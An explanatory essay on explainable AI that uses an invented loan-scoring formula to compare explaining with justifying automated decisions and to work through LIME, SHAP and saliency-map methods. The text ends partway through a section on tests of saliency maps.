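# When to trust explanations of automated decisions, and how explaining a decision differs from justifying it

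## What is being trusted when a decision is explained

Banks, hospitals and public bodies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, which patient needs attention and who qualifies for a benefit. Many of these models are too complicated for their users to follow, so developers have built separate methods to explain each output, such as with a list of reasons, a set of scores or a highlighted region on a scan. Researchers in this field, known as explainable AI, often say their aim is trust. They hope that people who see why a model produced an answer will know when to rely on it. Philosophers and lawyers have questioned this hope, because explaining what produced a decision is different from giving grounds for thinking it right.

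### One refused loan

A small invented case helps to keep these matters apart. A lender scores applicants on three features: steady income (A), low debt (B) and a long address history (C). Each counts as 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. The formula is

score = 20 + 30A + 40BC

and the lender approves anyone who reaches 60. The product BC equals 1 only for someone with both low debt and a long address history, so the 40 points come together or not at all. The applicant in this case has a steady income, high debt and a short address history (A = 1, B = 0, C = 0). She scores 50, and the lender refuses her.

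| Steady income (A) | Low debt (B) | Long address history (C) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | Refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 60 | Approve |
| **1** | **0** | **0** | **50** | **Refuse** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 | Approve |

If she only pays down her debt, or only waits for her address history to lengthen, her score stays at 50. Doing both raises it to 90. Steady income is worth 30 points but never changes a decision, because people with low debt and a long address history get their loan without it, and no one else can score above 50, even with it.

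The features are ordinary. In *Appendix C to Part 1002*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gives lenders sample refusal notices with reasons they can tick, including "temporary or irregular employment", "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "length of residence".

### Black boxes and explanations made afterwards

Anyone who has the loan formula can work out the result for every possible applicant. The formula is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough to read directly, like a short scorecard or a small decision tree. A black-box model is one that people cannot follow from input to output because it is too complex or too closely guarded. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, identifies both causes. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that uses more than 130 factors to predict whether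 someone will be arrested again. US courts use it in bail and parole decisions. A large neural network would stay opaque even if its owner published every number in it. The loan formula is a black box to the applicant only because the lender has not shown it to her.

Instead, she gets a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model's output. Many such methods never examine the model's internals. They feed in altered versions of her application, record how the score changes and build a simpler description of the pattern. The result is usually a local explanation, which covers only her refusal, whereas a global one would describe how the model treats applicants in general. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, a study of credit scoring under EU law, Górski (2026) links a person's ability to act on an explanation mainly to local explanations.

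A crude version of the procedure shows how much can go missing. Suppose the method changes one feature at a time. Lowering the debt leaves the score at 50, and so does lengthening the address history, while taking away the steady income drops it to 20. Each observation is correct. Yet the natural summary, that income matters and the other two features do not, would give her exactly the wrong idea of why the lender refused her. (LIME and SHAP, the best-known methods, vary several features together and share out the points by rules of their own.)

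Rudin holds that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the original model completely, she argues, would make the black box unnecessary. One that matches it 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. This argument is strong against a simplified stand-in for a whole model, but weaker against a limited claim about one case. "With debt this high, no income or address history would have secured the loan" is shorter than the formula and exactly true of it. But the applicant, who sees only the claim, cannot tell that it is true.

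### True of the model, or convincing to the reader

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to stop conflating two existing terms for this difficulty, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation seems to its reader. They describe faithfulness as how accurately the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. More recent work tends to define faithfulness in terms of the model's behaviour, which is easier to test than its reasoning. For example, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaves for a particular input.

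Suppose the lender had told the applicant that her income was too low for the amount she requested. She might well accept this, since lenders do refuse people for that reason. But the explanation would be false, because the formula doesn't include the loan amount and income never decides the outcome. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that readers can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not have needed the explanation. When people rate explanations, they are rating plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, and give the example of a judge who believes that such an explanation shows how a model arrived at its prediction of reoffending.

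Faithfulness also comes in degrees, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation of a complex model. Tests of faithfulness can disagree, as they might for the explanation "the lender refused her because her debt is high". If the lender still refuses her when her debt stays fixed and everything else varies, high debt was enough for a refusal. If the lender also refuses her when only her debt is lowered, high debt was not necessary for the refusal. Two common measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, roughly correspond to these two tests, and Shanklin and colleagues show that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. They conclude that the setting in which people use an explanation must help justify the choice of test. For someone who still wants the loan, the second test is surely the more important one, because it shows whether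 lowering her debt would change the decision.

### Three questions that come apart

Suppose the lender instead truthfully tells the applicant that, under its formula, her debt and her short address history together lost her the 40 points she needed. This explanation is true of the model, but it doesn't establish whether she is likely to be a poor risk, as the model predicted, or whether the decision to refuse her is defensible.

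The evidence on whether people who score 50 repay their loans comes from a record of how earlier borrowers fared, not from the formula. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call the grounds that such a record supplies epistemic justification. They observe that one can have these grounds without seeing inside the model, provided that the tests were large enough and that the people it now scores resemble the people in the tests. A lender that has always refused applicants at 50 will have little evidence about this group. In a short public answer, the philosophers Marc Lange and Peter Lipton (2005) used dinosaurs to show the difference between justifying a belief and explaining a fact. Fossils and the absence of living specimens justify the belief that dinosaurs died out. On the best current theory, they died out because a large object struck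 the earth, which is the explanation. Lange added that a justified belief can still be false. The lender may have good grounds for expecting the applicant to default, but she might have paid every instalment.

An explanation can also help users even when it misrepresents how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon get better at spotting the model's mistakes, although the highlights would never reflect how it made its decisions.

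The decision is defensible if it has what Huang and Grote call moral justification, meaning good grounds for holding that it was fair or permissible. They think an unreliable model's decisions will almost inevitably lack this justification, but reliability does not guarantee it. A model that forecasts patients' health costs well may still be the wrong tool for allocating care, since costs may not adequately reflect needs. In the loan case, even if people with short address histories really do miss more payments, some of them will be refugees or people who have left a violent partner, and a lender might be wrong to hold a recent move against them. The law also varies between places, even when the formula, its accuracy and its explanation are the same. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, as Górski quotes it, confines credit assessments to relevant information on income, expenses and "other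 financial and economic circumstances", and a European lender would have to argue that an address history belongs there. In the United States, "length of residence" is a line on the official sample form.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish the reasons that move an agent from the reasons that make an act right. They offer a starker case, a simple, fully transparent procedure for allocating donated organs that weighs all the accepted factors properly but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood the procedure would trust it less. They conclude, correctly, that understanding is not sufficient for trust. But the example also shows a benefit of explanation, because the procedure's transparency revealed the penalty.

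### When trust is warranted

If people stop trusting a procedure once they understand it, they had poor grounds for trusting it. Warranted trust rests on good evidence that the thing trusted deserves it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) make this idea testable. They argue that trust requires risk. The loan officer may approve someone who defaults, and the applicant may miss out on a loan she deserves. Trust also needs an object, which they call a contract, such as "this model predicts repayment well" or "this model does not discriminate by race". A model is trustworthy for a given contract if it can keep that contract, and a person's trust is warranted if the model's ability to do so causes the trust.

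Their example is a polished interface. Well-funded developers tend to produce both good models and good interfaces, so a user who trusts the interface will often be right. The trust is still unwarranted, because it would persist if the model got worse. They propose an experiment that would, roughly, measure people's trust, make the model worse or better, and measure their trust again. If the lender had replaced its formula with a coin toss but kept sending the same courteous letters, any applicants whose confidence stayed the same would have been trusting the letters.

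Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues identify two ways trust in a model can be warranted. A user can see that the model's reasoning matches reasoning she already has grounds to consider sound, or she can rely on evidence of how the model performs. An explanation can support the first kind of trust only if it is faithful to the model's reasoning and the user knows the subject. They note that a lay person gains nothing from a perfectly readable decision tree for a task that requires expert knowledge.

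### What doctors, customers and regulators need

A doctor or patient deciding whether to follow a piece of advice most needs the prediction to be likely to be right for this patient. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, a report on a 2022 panel discussion, makes the same point: doctors and patients often want to know that someone has tested the model adequately and that it behaves reliably. Shanklin and colleagues describe a narrower use for explanations, which is to help a clinician check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. The explanation must be faithful for this check, or the clinician will rely on the model for the wrong reasons. Most patients cannot make the check themselves. They also have to decide whether the treatment suits what they want from their lives, and no explanation of the model can help them with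 that.

A customer can respond to a refusal in two ways. One is recourse, which means accepting the decision as correct and changing one's circumstances to get a different one. For this the customer needs to know which changes will work, and a true reason for the refusal may not tell her. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives a test case from US public housing in which a family has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact alone bars admission. A language model, given the rules and the application, attributed the refusal to the assets alone and cited the correct regulation. A family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home. The loan applicant is in the same position if the lender mentions only her debt. Even a notice that listed both her debt and her length of residence might not help her much, since under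 the CFPB's guidance a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. She could reasonably fix one of the two without knowing whether that would be enough.

Contesting a decision means arguing that it was wrong and that the lender should reverse it. The customer needs evidence of a mistake, which may be in the data or in the model's logic, and Huang and Grote stress that the burden of finding it falls on her. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority tested both kinds of error in an online experiment, published in 2025 as *Credit where credit is due*. The method of explanation significantly affected people's ability to judge credit decisions, but the effect depended on the type of error. Finding an error may not be enough to get the decision reversed. If the lender had recorded the applicant's address history wrongly, correcting it would still leave her score at 50.

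A regulator wants to know whether a firm is obeying the law. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that financial supervisors use explanations to judge whether a model's outputs are appropriate, to hold firms accountable and to prevent discriminatory decisions. These tasks require different evidence. To check a refusal notice, a regulator needs a faithful explanation, because the CFPB does not let a lender tick the closest reason on the form if it used a different one. To check for discrimination, the regulator needs to know how decisions differ between groups of applicants, which one applicant's explanation cannot show, however accurate it is.

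The general quality of a model's explanations is not a safe guide to its fairness either. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a language model on European Court of Human Rights cases to predict which rights the applicants alleged a state had violated, then trained it again with a penalty intended to weaken social stereotypes. Over five training runs, the explanations became less faithful on the sufficiency measure, while the disparities between demographic groups did not shrink. This result comes from one model and one body of cases, so it shows that explanation quality can change without a matching change in fairness, but not how often that happens. The researchers conclude that auditors have to measure fairness directly.

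## How LIME and SHAP turn a decision into a list of reasons

LIME and SHAP both produce feature attributions, which are numbers for how much each input contributed to the output. A lender can send a refused applicant the few inputs that counted most against her as its reasons. Both methods need only the scores that the model gives to altered applications, so they work on both the three-feature loan formula and a large neural network. They differ in which altered applications they use and how much weight they give each one.

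### LIME fits a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Their idea was that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply close to one case, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. The method has five steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case by changing some of its features.
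2. Run the black-box model on each copy and record the output.
3. Weight each copy by how closely it resembles the original case.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, that predicts the recorded outputs from the features, with the heavily weighted copies counting most.
5. Report the simple model's coefficients as the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

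L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the black-box model, π is the weighting by nearness and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. L measures how badly g imitates f in the neighbourhood of the case:

L(f, g, π) = sum over all copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

For each copy, LIME takes the gap between the two models' outputs, squares it so that large misses cost disproportionately more, and multiplies it by the copy's weight. That weight is

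π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D(x, z) is the distance between the copy and the original case x. The width σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. With a small σ only near-identical copies matter, while with a very large one all copies count almost equally. The penalty Ω keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues fixed a maximum number of features and made the penalty infinite for any simple model that used more.

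In an early demonstration of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the posts held back for testing. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the data, which could not be seen from its accuracy alone. Ribeiro and colleagues also warned that a model that is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained may have no faithful linear explanation.

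The loan formula, 20 + 30A + 40BC, is non-linear in this way, because low debt (B) and a long address history (C) earn points only together. With three yes/no features there are just eight possible applications, so LIME can use them all. If all eight have equal weight, the best linear fit is

score ≈ 10 + 30A + 20B + 20C

Low debt and a long address history get 20 points each. This line misses the true score by 10 points for all eight applications. For the refused applicant, who has only a steady income (A), it gives 40 instead of 50. If she only paid down her debt, the line would give her 60, enough for a loan, but the lender's formula would still give her 50, and the lender would refuse her.

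Narrowing the neighbourhood changes this. If D is straight-line distance, D² for yes/no features is the number of features changed, and each further change multiplies a copy's weight by the same factor.

| Factor applied to the weight for each changed feature | Steady income (A) | Low debt (B) | Long address history (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all eight count equally) | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 1/2 | 30 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
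| 1/10 | 30 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 1/100 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the narrowest neighbourhood, LIME puts almost all the weight on her own application and the three that differ from it in one feature. It then gives nearly the same misleading result as the crude method of changing one feature at a time, and attributes almost none of the decision to debt or address history.

Every row of the table is a correct calculation, and the user has to decide which neighbourhood is relevant. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) have the user set the width to specify how local the explanation should be. Their parameter runs the other way from σ, so zero means that all inputs count equally. They also tested LIME on classification and regression tasks and found that its linear model systematically failed to reproduce the black box's output for the case being explained, as with the 40 instead of 50 here. Their method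 forces the linear model to match that output. Adding this constraint to the equal-weight fit gives 15 + 35A + 15B + 15C, which correctly puts the applicant at 50. It still predicts 65 if she pays down her debt, so it would mislead her about that step as before.

### SHAP shares out the distance from a baseline

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) objected that LIME's weighting, loss and penalty were heuristic choices. Their alternative, SHAP, adapts a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides among them the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for a baseline (the case or population chosen for comparison).

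One way to picture the calculation is to start from the baseline application and swap in the applicant's own values one at a time. Each swap may move the score, and the feature just swapped gets the credit or blame for the movement. Since a movement can depend on which swaps came before it, SHAP averages over every possible order. The formula for the attribution of feature i is

φ(i) = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

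Here n is the number of features, and S runs through every set of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. The value function v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The right-hand bracket is therefore the change in the model's output when feature i switches from its baseline value to the applicant's, after the features in S have already switched. The left-hand bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

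Take as the baseline an applicant with no steady income but with low debt and a long address history (0, 1, 1). This person scores 60 and only just gets a loan. The calculation for the refused applicant's debt has four parts:

| Features already swapped | Share of orders | Score before the debt is swapped | Score after | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 60 | 20 | −40 |
| Income | 1/6 | 90 | 50 | −40 |
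| Address history | 1/6 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Income and address history | 1/3 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Her debt lowers her score by 40 points in half the orders and has no effect in the other half, so its attribution is −20. Her address history also gets −20, for the same reason. Her income adds 30 points in every order, so its attribution is +30. The three attributions sum to −10, the difference between her score of 50 and the baseline of 60.

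Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy: the baseline output plus all the attributions equals the model's output for the case. They proved that, among methods that explain an output by adding up one number per feature, only Shapley's formula combines local accuracy with two further properties. The first is that a missing feature gets zero. The second, consistency, is that a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. Local accuracy is an advantage over LIME, whose numbers need not add up to any particular total. However, the proof takes the value function as given. As Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, it does not settle which value function, and therefore which baseline, to use.

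The baseline is often a whole population. In one version, v(S) keeps the applicant's values for the features in S and averages the model's output over other people's values for the rest. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes this version as widely used, and also proves limits on what even exact SHAP values reveal about a complex model. The following table shows the refused applicant's attributions against four baselines, the last of which averages over all eight possible applications as if each were equally common.

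| Baseline | Baseline score | Steady income (A) | Low debt (B) | Long address history (C) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1), the best possible applicant | 90 | 0 | −20 | −20 | −40 |
| (1, 0, 1), refused, with high debt | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1), only just approved | 60 | +30 | −20 | −20 | −10 |
| Average of all eight | 45 | +15 | −5 | −5 | +5 |

All four rows describe the same model, applicant and refusal. Against the best possible applicant, her income gets zero because both have steady incomes. Against someone else who was refused with the same score, there is no gap to divide. A lender could arrive at this strange-looking baseline in good faith. If most applicants had steady incomes, high debts and long address histories, the median value of each feature would give (1, 0, 1), and a refused applicant would receive a row of zeros. Against the average of all eight, she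 comes out 5 points ahead, with her income as the largest item, which is also accurate but an odd explanation to give someone who was refused a loan.

A SHAP value also doesn't predict what a change would achieve. Paying off her debt would not raise the applicant's score at all, though she could easily take the −20 beside it to mean that she would gain 20 points and reach 70. The −20 is an average over the different orders in which her details can be swapped into someone else's application. In half of those orders, the address history is still long when the debt changes, whereas hers is short. Lundberg and Lee's guarantee concerns how the values add up, and it holds exactly in this case.

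The averaging also involves a choice of whom to average over. Lundberg and Lee originally defined v(S) by averaging only over people who match the applicant on the features in S. They then suggested assuming that features are independent, which simplifies the calculation to an average over everyone. The two versions can differ when features go together. Suppose half of all applicants had steady incomes, and the form also asked about a pension, which exactly those people had. The formula ignores pensions. Averaging over matching people would still split the 15 points for income equally between income and pension, because knowing whether someone has a pension reveals whether their income is steady. Averaging over everyone would give all 15 to income. A lender checking which inputs its formula uses would want to average over everyone, whereas a researcher studying which facts about people go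 with high scores might prefer to average over matching people.

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as features are added, because three features have eight subsets but twenty have more than a million. Lundberg and Lee proposed Kernel SHAP, which estimates the values from a sample of subsets by fitting a weighted linear model, as LIME does. Its weights come from Shapley's formula instead of from nearness to the case. The baseline and the case have infinite weight, which forces the fitted model to match the black box at both.

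### What the numbers are compared with

A correctly calculated attribution can still mislead readers who don't know which baseline the inputs were compared with. Sarpong and Commey give a two-feature example of this "disagreement without error". The model multiplies its inputs, and both equal 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit. Against (1, 0), the second input gets all of it. Both results are right, but the first measures the effect of changing both inputs and the second measures the effect of changing only the second input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a study of how such methods behave on physical systems, warns that an "important" variable may just be the one furthest from the chosen baseline.

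In image recognition, a blank or blurred picture can serve as a natural baseline, although even this is a choice. Loan applications have no equivalent, because an applicant with no debt, no income and no history is still a specific, unusual applicant rather than an absence of information. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change an attribution.

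US lending rules allow this choice. The sample refusal form is part of Regulation B, and Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, explain that the regulation's official interpretations describe several ways to select the reasons for a refusal. A lender can compare the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants. These two comparisons correspond to the last two rows of the table for the loan case. Debt and address history are the only negative items in both rows, so the notice would list the same reasons.

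When applicants' records vary more, the largest reason for a refusal can depend on the comparison group. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit-bureau data and examined one refused applicant who had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue payment) and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. Compared with narrow passers whose delinquency histories were more similar, and who used 27% of their revolving credit on average, revolving credit contributed most. The model and the applicant's record were the same both times, but the delinquency counted for less in the second comparison because that group had similar problems. The second comparison may well be more useful to the applicant, who can pay down a card balance but can't undo a missed payment.

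The lender must also decide which output to explain. The attributions so far have divided up the score, but the lender could instead explain the decision, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Only people with both low debt and a long address history are approved, so the decision is B × C. Compared with the applicant who was only just approved, her debt and address history now get −½ each, and her steady income gets 0 instead of the +30 it got when the score was explained. An explanation of the score therefore lists her income as a strength, even though it could never have affected the outcome.

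People who receive attributions seldom learn about any of these choices. Sarpong and Commey observe that users rarely see a method's mathematical assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them in research papers. A refusal notice could cover the most important item in a few words, such as "compared with the lowest-scoring applicants we approved". Without this, someone who finds "length of residence" on her notice can't tell what comparison put it there, or whether the lender chose that comparison because it was convenient. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) stress this danger in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, for cases where the two sides have opposing interests.

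### How often methods disagree, and how people choose

Since the methods make different comparisons, they would be expected to give different reasons for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, were the first to study how often this happens and what people do about it. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists who used such explanations at work, at three US companies. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees minded when the methods gave different top features, a different order or opposite signs. They did not mind if only the numbers differed, since 24 of them thought that numbers from different methods were not directly comparable.

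Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets of tables, text and images. The methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes in each input. One test used a neural network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants to predict whether COMPAS, the risk tool used in US courts, would rate them high or low risk. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The disagreement was worse with news articles, where for most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words appeared at the same rank in both lists. On images, by contrast, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when both used the same image regions as features, with a rank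 correlation of 0.90.

Poor approximation probably explains little of this disagreement. The defendant data has only seven features, so Kernel SHAP could cover all 128 subsets and give exact Shapley values. The team also increased the number of samples for the other methods until the results settled. Most of the disagreement seems to have come from the methods' definitions. If so, the question of which explanation is correct may have no answer until someone specifies the comparison they care about.

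Few of the people in the final part of the study approached it this way. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants, 12 of whom had also been interviewed, pairs of explanations for the neural network's predictions. They had selected pairs that disagreed strongly. Asked which explanation they would rely on, participants answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. Kernel SHAP was the favourite, chosen in 67% of the disagreements in which it appeared, while one gradient method was chosen in only 7%. The reasons people gave fell into three main groups:

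- A third said that one method was inherently better, for instance because its theory was more rigorous or its paper more recent.
- Another 32% said that one explanation fitted their intuition better.
- A further 23% said that LIME and SHAP were the right tools for tabular data.

Choosing an explanation by intuition means choosing the more plausible one, but Jacovi and Goldberg argued that plausibility is no evidence of faithfulness. The rigour of a method's theory is a better reason to choose it, but doesn't show that the method's comparison suits the purpose. One participant did recognise this, and said the choice depended on whether one wanted to compare someone with a baseline individual or describe the model's immediate local behaviour.

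The study's most quoted figure is that 86% of participants resolved disagreements by ad hoc rules or did not know how to. This figure covers the 14 people who said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, five had no clear approach, and only two mentioned measuring how faithful the explanations were. The study recruited these small groups through mailing lists, largely for explainability specialists, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general. However, one would expect specialists to have better answers than most.

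### Measurements from 2026

More recent work has found that a single method can give different reasons for the same decision. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same predictions. In one example, a credit model confidently refused an applicant called Alice. One run gave the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the top three factors. Another run, with the same model and application, gave her savings, her checking account and her credit history instead. If Alice were shown one list, she would have no way of knowing that the other existed.

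The difference comes largely from the baseline. To save time, SHAP users usually fill in missing features from a small random sample of people, and each run can draw a different sample. Hwang and colleagues used 100 people per sample, a size common in SHAP's official tutorials, and compared five runs on each of four datasets with several kinds of model. They found that the top features changed substantially throughout, even for predictions in which the model was highly confident. Explanations often looked stable when compared by the size of the features' scores, even though the features' ranking had changed considerably. Larger samples help but take longer to compute, and even with 100 people, one run covering 9,000 loan cases took about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

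This disagreement differs from the kind Krishna and colleagues measured because the runs were all meant to estimate the same thing, a comparison with the whole training population. The variation between them is therefore error, and making the runs agree doesn't necessarily remove that error. Replacing the random sample with a fixed summary of typical cases made the results more consistent, but they could then be far from those calculated with the full population.

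Even the way a lender records a feature can change its attribution. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. He then rounded the ages of 120 people into three, five or ten bands and ran the unchanged model on them. With three equal-width bands, everyone under about 41 became 29. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94%, depending on the banding, had a large change in the SHAP value for age with no change of class. Patel shows that, for SHAP, rounding the ages is exactly equivalent to explaining a slightly different person against a slightly different baseline. The ranking of features hardly changed, however, so a customer who receives only the top reasons would seldom notice.

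Patel also reran each method unchanged to measure random variation in its results. LIME was between 2.5 and 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP, but the two had different computing budgets, so this compares particular settings rather than the methods at their best. In four of the six banding conditions, the change in LIME's raw coefficient for age was no larger than the random variation between reruns, so a single before-and-after comparison would have meant little. LIME's standard software also sorts every continuous feature into four bands by default. Patel had to switch this off because LIME would otherwise have already been banding the ages. People who leave the default on are making a choice about the explanation, probably without realising it.

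None of these studies could check attributions against a correct answer, because real data doesn't come with one. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) avoided this problem by inventing three tasks with known rules, training neural networks on them and comparing five methods, including a new one introduced in the paper. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a method put the features in exactly the right order.

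| Task | LIME | SHAP | Katakam's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Non-linear rule with few relevant features | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Rule with interacting features | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

LIME did well when the true rule was linear and badly when features interacted, as low debt and a long address history do in the loan formula. Katakam's method had the highest rank correlation on all three tasks, but LIME was better at picking out the most important features in the linear task, and SHAP was slightly better at this in the non-linear one. Katakam also tested the methods on two real datasets by removing the features that each method ranked highest and retraining the model to see how much accuracy it lost. All five methods performed about equally, with his own last on one dataset and third on the other.

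Katakam also had to define a correct attribution for the invented tasks, and chose to multiply each feature's distance from the average by the slope of the true rule at that point. Shapley values use a different comparison, so the two can disagree. Suppose the rule is x₀x₁ + x₂, the average of every feature is 0, and a case has the values 1, 1 and 0.8. Katakam's standard gives the features 1, 1 and 0.8, which ranks x₂ last. Exact Shapley values split the product between its two features and give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which ranks x₂ first. SHAP would therefore lose points here even if it calculated the Shapley values exactly. Katakam's own method starts from the same slope-times-distance calculation as the standard, so the scores partly reflect which comparison the benchmark treats as correct. That can't be the whole reason for the method's success, since a simpler method based on the same calculation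 scored lower than SHAP on all three tasks.

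## How saliency maps are made and how they have been tested

A chest X-ray consists of tens of thousands of pixels that mean little individually, unlike named features such as debt or income. Explanations of image classifiers are therefore usually saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that, according to some method, influenced the output. A doctor might see a red patch over one lung. The meaning of the patch depends on the method that produced it, and researchers still disagree about how to check whether a map is right.

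### Three ways to compute a map

A classifier gives an image x a score for each possible label. Call its score for one label, such as "collapsed lung", f(x). Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, set out the formulas for several methods, including the three most relevant here. The simplest is the plain gradient:

map(p) = ∂f(x) / ∂x(p)

Here x(p) is the brightness of pixel p, so the map records how steeply the score would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. The picture usually shows only the size of this slope, not whether the score would rise or fall. A bright spot therefore means that the score is sensitive to small changes there, not that the spot produced the score. Suppose a score depends on a single pixel, rising from 0 to 1 as the pixel goes from black to half brightness, then staying at 1. If the pixel is fully bright, its slope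 is zero and it appears dark on the map, although the whole score comes from it.

Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the slope along a path. The path starts at a baseline image b, usually a black one, and gradually fades in the real image:

map(p) = (x(p) − b(p)) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(b + t(x − b)) / ∂x(p)] dt

At t = 0 the image is the baseline, and at t = 1 it is the real one. In the one-pixel example, the slope is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 1. Multiplying that by the pixel's distance from black, which is also 1, gives the pixel the full score of 1. As with SHAP, the values add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real image and the baseline, and a bright spot on the map accounts for a large share of that difference. The choice of baseline also matters as much as it does for SHAP. A pixel as dark as the baseline gets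 zero, however much the model depends on its being dark. This is a problem for X-rays of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), because the escaped air looks dark.

Grad-CAM works with patterns instead of pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network contains many feature maps, which are coarse grids recording where in the image each learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights these grids and adds them together:

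w(k) = average over all cells (i, j) of ∂f / ∂A(k, i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, sum over k of w(k) × A(k, i, j))

A(k, i, j) is the strength of pattern k in cell (i, j), and w(k) is how much the score rises, on average, when that pattern gets stronger. Replacing negative totals with zero removes the cells that count against the label. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the image, which produces soft blobs. In many common networks, the grid for an image 224 pixels wide has only 7 × 7 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels. A bright region means that patterns favouring the label were strong in or near it.

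### Scrambling the model

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. In their first test, they replaced the learned weights of trained networks, including a widely used photograph classifier, with random numbers. They started at the layer nearest the output and worked back until no learned weights remained, comparing the new map with the original at each stage.

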